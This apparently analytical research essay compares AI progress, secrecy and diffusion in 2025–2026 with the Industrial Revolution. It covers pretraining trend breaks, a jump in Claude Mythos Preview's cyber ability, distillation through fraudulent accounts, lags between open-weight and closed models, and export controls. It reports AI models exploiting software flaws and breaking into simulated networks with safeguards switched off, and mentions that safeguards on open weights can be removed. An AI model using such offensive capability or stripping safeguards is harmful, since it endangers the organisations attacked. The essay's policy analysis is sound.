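Progress since the transformer looks less lumpy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly available training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made small models 12.0 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. The data improved through broader collection and more careful filtering, which sounds much more like the many small lumps Hanson has in mind. But the experiment doesn't measure each data improvement separately,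 and Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models. They think research on methods mainly helped by preventing very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a measure of efficiency at small scale.

Older software also seems to have improved fairly steadily. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. She warned that such a review was more likely to include fields with good measurements and rapid progress.

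The best duty of a steam engine, meaning the work it did per bushel of coal, rose from Smeaton's 9.45 million foot-pounds in 1772 to about 100 million in the early 1840s. On the same logarithmic scale, the step from Smeaton's engine to Watt's of 1776 accounts for about 35% of that increase. The two years in which Samuel Grose introduced better insulation account for another 22%. The best engine improved in large steps both under Watt's patent and when dozens of engineers were sharing their results. Some of the unevenness in progress evidently comes from the technology and not from the number of people working on it.

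Concentration may still affect who finds the innovations that produce the largest jumps. An innovation that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and might even make a small model worse. A university group would have good reason to abandon it, while a company with a very large data centre could discover its benefit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such innovations also benefit large developers the most.

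### OpenAI's trend break of 2026

The clearest recent break in a trend is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track pretraining with a measure called loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens.

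A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of its models' losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

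*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits trend lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, leaving out one unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

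The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a backlog of improvements is the most natural explanation. OpenAI had failed to train much larger base models for about two years, while its researchers kept improving their methods. Once it solved the training problems, it could apply all these improvements at once and use much more compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described one model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

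Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same plateau in the data, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If gw is right, OpenAI accidentally left a large gain unused, like the company without a sales department. Christiano's argument implies that a profit-seeking developer shouldn't do this for long, but a technical obstacle can delay even a developer that knows the gain is there.

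Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. The sample of code is small, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the measurements might explain the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also measures only part of what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index. OpenAI's products had therefore improved a great deal while its pretraining had not.

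In 2026, a sevenfold change in OpenAI's pretraining does not seem to have produced an equally large change in the field's progress, at least on two broad capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither index shows the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

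A similar argument concerns Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic was only benefiting from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well.

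Progress from using up a backlog should slow once the backlog is gone, but AI that speeds up research could keep progress fast or make it faster. A few months of data from two companies isn't enough to show which explanation matters more.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, made the year's best-documented jump in a single skill, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits known software flaws, for example by finding an input that lets an attacker run any program. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

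Epoch AI saw much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find the flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a software library already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

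The UK's AI Security Institute also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

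Anthropic's lead was shorter than seven months, because its rivals were also improving quickly. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, by mid-May, outside testing suggested that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. In June, Epoch AI still judged Mythos Preview much better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at exploits. It estimated that the two were about four months apart, near the bottom of the range that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive, but its estimates are very uncertain and cover only one skill.

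Mythos therefore partly supports both sides of the older debate. A single developer produced an unusually large advance, as Yudkowsky would expect, but at least one rival was close behind, as Hanson would expect.

### How steady research becomes a visible step

A developer's research can improve steadily while its products improve in jumps, because a large training run is too expensive to repeat after every small discovery. Suppose a company's methods improve enough each month to add one point to its next model's score. If it trains a new model every six months, its best score stays the same for six months and then rises by six points. If one run fails and the company waits another six months, the score rises by twelve points with the next model.

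Compute has the same effect. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model that scores 30% on their test would score about 49% with ten times the compute. A company could first train intermediate models with two, four and eight times the original compute, which would score about 35%, 41% and 47%. But training all four models would take 2.4 times as much compute as training only the largest. A company short of chips therefore has good reason to skip the intermediate models, though it can use much smaller ones to predict roughly how the largest will perform.

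The company's staff can watch a model improve during training. The early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, and the April version was much better. dprkay thinks METR's data on Anthropic include early and late versions of the same models, 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Customers who see only the finished model see all of these small gains at once.

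Outsiders can miss even more when models are unreleased. When OpenAI published its record in November 2026, it already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026). If OpenAI releases that model months later, an advance its researchers have been using for some time may look sudden to outsiders. Outside inspectors can see more than the public but may not be free to describe it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

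Having more developers would make the jumps smaller only if they released their models at different times. If they all waited for the same new chips, or kept their best models private, the public could still see several companies make large jumps in the same month.

### Why the largest steam inventions spread slowly

Watt's engine more than doubled the best duty in four years, but it did not suddenly change British industry. Boulton and Watt put up only about two pumping engines a year in Cornwall. Each engine needed its own castings and building, and skilled mechanics to assemble it. Almost ninety years after Newcomen's first engine, steam still supplied less than half of Britain's power.

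Later improvements spread slowly too, even when they were free to copy, because mines had to rebuild or replace their engines one at a time. A jump in the best engine's performance therefore raised the power available to industry only gradually.

An AI developer can replace the model behind its service for every customer on the same day, although hospitals and factories may still need years to change how they work. If a mining district has 50 engines of equal power and one of them doubles its duty, the average duty rises by 2%. If all AI models start with the same score on some test and a company with 30% of all users doubles its model's score, the average score across users rises by 30% at once.

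## Can an inventor, a laboratory or a country keep its advances to itself?

Parliament spent more than a century trying to keep British techniques in Britain. A 1719 Act forbade skilled craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and punished anyone who tried to recruit them. The main worry then was losing ironfounders and watchmakers. After about 1750 foreign agents became more interested in textiles, and Parliament began to ban exports of machinery too. A 1774 Act covered tools for making cotton and linen, a 1781 Act added models and plans, and a 1785 Act extended the ban to tools for working iron and steel.

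The laws had some early success. Around 1719 the financier John Law had brought British craftsmen to France, and warnings from British diplomats persuaded them to come home. But some of the chief recruiters soon returned to France and resumed recruiting.

Enforcement became harder as industry grew. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) traces enforcement from 1780 to 1843 using the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of it. He finds that officials were very ingenious, but that the policy became increasingly self-contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting much machinery until 1843. Between those dates, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a spinning machine there, while his former employer needed a licence to ship the same machine.

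Customs officers were too few and too poorly equipped to stop smuggling. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it.

### Spies, exiles and emigrants

France had the most organised programme for acquiring British techniques. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, brought skilled Lancashire workers to the young cotton industry in Rouen. In 1756 the French government made him inspector-general of foreign manufactures, a job that included recruiting more workers. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he also obtained samples of British products, tools and minerals. John Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept recruiting key workers and acquiring machinery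 despite the 1719 Act.

Some emigrants were very well paid. William Wilkinson, whose brother John bored Watt's cylinders, earned 60,000 livres a year for setting up cannon foundries and blast furnaces in France, a salary Meisenzahl and Mokyr call astronomical. William Cockerill and his sons built the Continent's most successful machine-making works at Verviers, in what is now Belgium, and supplied machines that British manufacturers were not allowed to export.

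Samuel Slater carried cotton spinning to the United States. He had served an apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Arkwright, and he left for America in 1789 without any drawings. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown already owned imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and the machines began spinning in December 1790.

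The table gives the usual dates for four techniques. They mark the first successful use, which could come long before the technique was common.

| Technique | First used in Britain | First used abroad | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | about 1764 | France, 1771 | 7 years |
| Watt's pumping engine, foreign copy | 1776 | Prussia, 1785 | 9 years |
| Arkwright's water-powered spinning mill | 1771 | Rhineland, 1783 | 12 years |
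| | | Rhode Island, 1790 | 19 years |
| Smelting iron with coke | 1709 | France, 1785 | 76 years |

The jenny, a hand-powered machine that a good carpenter could build, reached France fastest. Arkwright's mill took longer because it needed precise metal parts, a water wheel and a trained workforce. Coke smelting took the longest, though the 76-year delay exaggerates how far France was behind, because most British ironmasters did not use coke before the 1750s either.

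### Why skilled people mattered more than machines

A drawing was of little use without someone who knew how to work from it, and silk is the clearest example. In 1607 the Italian engineer Vittorio Zonca published a detailed picture of a water-powered machine for twisting silk thread. The historian Carlo Cipolla found that a copy of the book had been on the open shelves of Oxford's Bodleian Library since at least 1620. Yet nobody in England built a successful silk mill of this kind until about a century later, after John Lombe had gone to Italy to study the machines.

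Prussian officials sent an engineer to England to study Watt's steam engine, and a copy began pumping at a mine near Hettstedt in 1785. It worked poorly until the mine hired a mechanic from England.

The emigration law does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because foreign manufacturers still relied on British workers 16 years after its repeal. In 1840, a British official told a parliamentary committee that most directors and foremen of cotton mills around Vienna had come from Manchester and Glasgow. Local workers could see the machines every day but still needed experienced people to run the mills.

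The same dependence brought foreign inventors to Britain. The Swiss inventor Aimé Argand failed to build and sell his new oil lamp in Paris, so in the 1780s he took it to Britain, where Boulton helped him. He went looking for skills he could not find in Paris, although no French law kept them from him. He did not make a fortune in Britain either.

Costs and markets affected the lags too. In Allen's account, France had about 900 jennies around 1790 and Britain about 20,000, because French wages were lower and the machine saved less money there. Jeremy argues in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* that entrepreneurs in the Philadelphia region picked only parts of the British technology, and that their choices depended on market forces and technical limits as well as government policy. The bans probably caused some delay, since recruiters had to work in secret and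 pay for the risk. But the skill they restricted took years to learn, which protected Britain's lead more than customs enforcement did.

### How an AI advance gets out

AI developers face the same problem Parliament did, but their advances can reach rivals in more ways. The only developer with an advance can control some of these almost completely and others hardly at all.

Of the ways advances spread, publication is the easiest to control. Google let others use the transformer by publishing it in 2017, but a company can keep its next discovery secret. Because only a few companies work at the frontier, a few decisions not to publish can hide a large share of new methods. In industrial Britain, one mechanic's secrecy hid less, because thousands of others might share what they knew.

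Staff can take methods with them even if nobody publishes. A researcher who has helped to train a large model knows which problems arose and which remedies failed, much as Slater knew how to run a spinning mill. Contracts can forbid employees to take documents, but not to remember what they learned. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce noncompete clauses. A company can divide the work so that few people know all of it, but this also makes it harder for its researchers to help one another.

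A rival can also train its model on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, ran campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged under 700 exchanges, so it could look like an ordinary busy customer. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but it can fully prevent distillation only by not selling the model.

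It's unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months, which many observers took as proof of dependence. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, as a counterexample. Moonshot also attributes the earlier Kimi K3 to its own innovations in model design. This is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers can improve without new access to American models. But K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it could still benefit from any distillation used for K3 before the defences improved.

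A rival that stole a model's parameters could run the model at once, but would not learn all the methods needed to train its successor. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Arbel and Tokson warn that security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out a capable state. Because development is concentrated, there are only a few sites to protect, but spies also know where to look.

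Open-weight release is the only one of these routes that is both deliberate and irreversible. Users can keep private copies, pass them on and remove the safeguards. A single holder can prevent this by never releasing the model, but as more developers hold equally capable models, release increasingly depends on the least cautious one. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one holder, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

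Finally, somebody else may make the same discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release still revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked at scale. Rivals moved researchers to it, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. A company can delay revealing that an approach works by keeping a successful model private. It can't stop rivals from having the same idea, though few of them may have the compute to test it.

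### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines results from many tests. For each major open-weight model, he looks for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

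The lag on any one day depends partly on when developers release their models. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4. The lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Several earlier models were 71 to 130 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the cybersecurity version of that index. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*;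 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | Best at the time | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
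| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long chains of correct steps, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap.

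Public tests may understate how far the followers lag, because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are private. A single test can be very misleading. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in August the model scored 84.5% on a test of reasoning about software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which on its own would suggest that GLM-5.3 had no lag.

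### What a lag of three months is worth

A lag says more about the balance between leader and follower once it is combined with the pace of progress. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

One measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimated in January 2026 that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a lag of 93 days means that the best closed model could handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as the best open-weight model could (2^(93/89)).

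In cybersecurity, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, while AISI's February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. The table uses the middle of Barry's range, 6.5 months, and includes Cornish steam engines for comparison. Their best duty grew by 4.7% a year between 1813 and 1838, doubling in about 15 years, and the average engine took about 12 years to catch up with the best.

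| Follower | Lag | Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 93 days | 89 days | 2.1 times |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | 89 days | 4.0 times |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6.5 months | 5.7 months | 2.2 times |
| The same, with AISI's doubling time | 6.5 months | 4.7 months | 2.6 times |
| Average Cornish engine | 12 years | 15 years | 1.7 times |

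The length of tasks that AI can complete now grows proportionally more in three months than the efficiency of Cornish steam engines did in twelve years. The two measures are too different for a closer comparison, but the difference in pace shows why short lags can still matter.

The formula is only a rough guide even within AI. It combines a lag from one set of tests with a doubling time from another, and Fithian found that some doublings of the time horizon are much easier than others. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both models equally cancels out when one model's time horizon is divided by the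 other's. A doubling time 10% shorter or longer would change the advantage from 2.1 to about 2.2 or 1.9.

A larger worry is that the pace may have changed since January. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the doubling time had fallen to two months, the same 93-day lag would correspond to a factor of about 2.9.

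Money can make up for part of a gap this size. In the cybersecurity study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed attempts and let it write up to ten million tokens. An attacker with an open-weight model might offset a twofold disadvantage by letting the model work longer. That is often affordable. AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. However, V4-Pro did not get as far, and extra spending may help a weaker model less.

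### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used its lead in cybersecurity to give defenders a head start. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

How long the head start lasted depends on which competitor it is measured against. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index but caution that some are based on only a few tests.

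| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March | 157 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April, restricted | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, open-weight | August | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 171 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower than Mythos in the same month, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed to have caught up by mid-May. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, for general use on June 9. By September both companies had clearly better models. Among the best-funded developers, Anthropic's lead therefore lasted between one and five months.

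Open-weight models took longer. In late October, more than six months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was still five points below it. This delay probably matters more to defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers, refuse dangerous requests and ban accounts, although some attackers will get around these measures. Nobody can do this once attackers run a model on their own computers. AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

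Moonshot also chose to extend that time. It measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced that ability before releasing the parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The reduction may not last, because others can train the model further on those skills.

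The defenders did find many flaws, as the sharp rise in reports that April and May suggests, but they also have to write fixes, and customers have to install them. Suppose finding a flaw takes two months, writing and testing a fix takes one, and customers take another three to install it. The whole process then takes six months, so a lag of six and a half months leaves two weeks to spare, but a lag of four months leaves customers exposed for two months.

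Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. In a controlled test, Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, and early access to a better model doesn't shorten that time.

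Political disputes also used up some of the interval. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on June 23 that intelligence leaders from the US-led Five Eyes alliance expected a dramatic increase in cyber threats within months. Meanwhile, infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

The work was still unfinished in October, when security researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and in GitLab, a service for managing code. The Next Web reported that the PHP flaws were found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, so six months of restricted access to Mythos had not been enough to get them fixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats the episode, known as "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to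 materialise. He is also encouraged that more people and money were going into repairs, although emergency responders were under strain.

By December the leading models had moved well beyond the ability that Anthropic had restricted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling all organisations that the risk had changed, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

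Anthropic's restriction gave some important organisations a useful head start that a public release in April would have denied them. But the delay lasted only a few months, and many organisations needed longer. It worked only because Anthropic's nearest rivals did not release open weights.

### Controls on chips and AI technology

Governments today have more powerful tools than Parliament had. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to stay within them. But in December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Britain relaxed its machinery ban in a similar way in 1825, when the Board of Trade began to license some exports.

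A ban on chips is easier to enforce than a ban on spinning machines. A foreign mechanic could build a copy of a spinning mule in a workshop, but nobody can copy an advanced chip that way. Only one company makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and very few companies can manufacture the chips. Modern companies also fear losing access to the American market. In the Industrial Revolution, according to the blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, even insurers helped smugglers. But chips are small and valuable, so people do smuggle them, and Chinese developers have also rented chips in other countries.

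Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls can't explain the whole difference, because American companies also have more money and would have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls.

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and future open-source exports would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's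 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft would therefore do little to stop advances that Chinese developers choose to release. Moonshot, for example, published the parameters of K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the model appeared. The draft also does not restrict the kind of access that a rival could use to distil a Chinese model. It could matter more for unpublished methods. If Chinese developers take the lead in some area, the government could tighten these rules, and open-weight release could then become much less common.

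### Do ideas leak faster than chips can hold them back?

Arbel and Tokson believe that an AI lead can't last, because knowledge leaks and racing ahead mostly helps competitors to follow. They accept that a few countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chip-printing machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, huge investment and unwritten manufacturing skill. But they think AI advances spread much more easily, through papers, model outputs and staff moves. They also argue that o1 shifted the competition from compute towards methods, where Chinese laboratories could innovate rather than follow.

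The evidence on lags supports them up to a point. Chinese developers have had about a seventh of the compute that went to the United States, yet have stayed only three to seven months behind. But they have remained behind. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, one reason is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. The largest developers are usually the first that can afford to find out what the next models can do.

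Simple arithmetic shows how both views can be right. Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and more chips and better methods together multiply what each can achieve with its budget by G every year. Even if every method leaked immediately, the follower would need

log R ÷ log G

years to reach the leader's present level. With R = 10 and G = 10, the lag is one year. Cutting the follower's chips in half makes R = 20, but the lag grows only to 1.3 years, an increase of less than four months. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead without making it much longer. To add each further month, they would have to remove about 17% of the chips that the follower still has.

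Actual lags are shorter than a year, perhaps because followers concentrate their chips on fewer projects, copy the leaders' answers, or skip experiments that others have shown to be useless. The formula also leaves out a threshold. If finding the next advance requires a training run that the follower cannot afford, the follower has to wait for someone else to find it, however quickly the idea leaks afterwards.

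A developer can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model to itself. Raschka measures each lag from a closed model's public release, and he points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and the best open-weight model matched it 93 days after release, the real lag would be about nine months. At a doubling time of 89 days, the company's advantage would be a factor of about 8.5 instead of 2.1. Outsiders would also have no product to study or distil for the first six months. The company would give up six months of revenue from the model, a heavy loss when it has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts to pay for. A government project, or a company that earned more from using its model than from selling access to it, would have less reason to release the model.

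## Are a few developers easier to steer than thousands of inventors?

Steering a technology means changing how fast it develops, what people develop it for or how they use it. A developer that keeps an advance to itself controls who can use it, but steering can work even when the technology is no secret. In 1833, for example, Parliament limited children's working hours in textile mills, although mill owners already understood the machines.

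### Machine-breakers and factory inspectors

Workers tried to steer British industry by force. In March 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the stocking frames of employers who cut wages or made cheap stockings that fell apart. They signed letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, and became known as Luddites. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers broke shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms.

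The knitters objected mainly to how employers used the stocking frame, not to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. They and the cloth finishers also sought legal protection. The finishers had relied on a Tudor statute against gig mills, machines that raised the nap on cloth, until Parliament repealed it in 1809. In 1812 the knitters promoted a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

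In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Knitters had destroyed roughly 1,000 of the Midlands' 25,000 or so frames. Some employers raised wages for a while, but no technique disappeared. When attackers wrecked John Heathcoat's lace machines at Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon and kept making lace. Farm labourers had more success in 1830. They broke hundreds of threshing machines, and many farmers in southern England went back to threshing by hand for years.

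After crowds destroyed cotton machinery in Lancashire in 1779, magistrates meeting at Preston resolved that even a ban on such machines throughout Britain would only establish them abroad.

The Factory Acts were more successful. They regulated how owners ran their mills, not what engineers could invent. An 1802 act limited pauper apprentices in cotton mills to 12 hours' work a day, and an 1819 act barred cotton mills from employing children under nine. Both relied on local magistrates for enforcement, which was rare. Some magistrates owned mills, and Parliament eventually barred mill owners from hearing cases under the acts. The 1833 act, which covered most textile mills, created four full-time government inspectors. It limited children under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to 12. Later acts required mill owners to fence dangerous machinery and limited women and teenagers to 10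 hours a day.

Even in industrial Britain, concentrated industries were easier to regulate. Four inspectors could have some effect on the mills because these were large, conspicuous buildings and there were only a few thousand. Small workshops and work done at home mostly escaped regulation until 1867. The soda works that used the French process were easier still to control, because there were fewer than a hundred. They released acid gas over the surrounding countryside until an 1863 act required them to condense at least 95% of it. Within about a year, an inspector found that less than 2% was escaping on average.

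A pause on invention itself would have been harder to impose. Mechanics could improve machines they already owned, in private and without a licence. About 40% of the inventors in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample never patented anything, so refusing patents would have left much of their work unaffected. Governments also had no scarce input to withhold, since coal, iron and skilled mechanics were available in every industrial district. And Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, so its governments wanted more industry.

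Near-universal obedience would not have been enough either. If each of Hanlon's 8,328 patentees had a 99% chance of complying with a ban, about 83 of them would have broken it. With five developers and the same odds, there is a 95% chance that all five would comply.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

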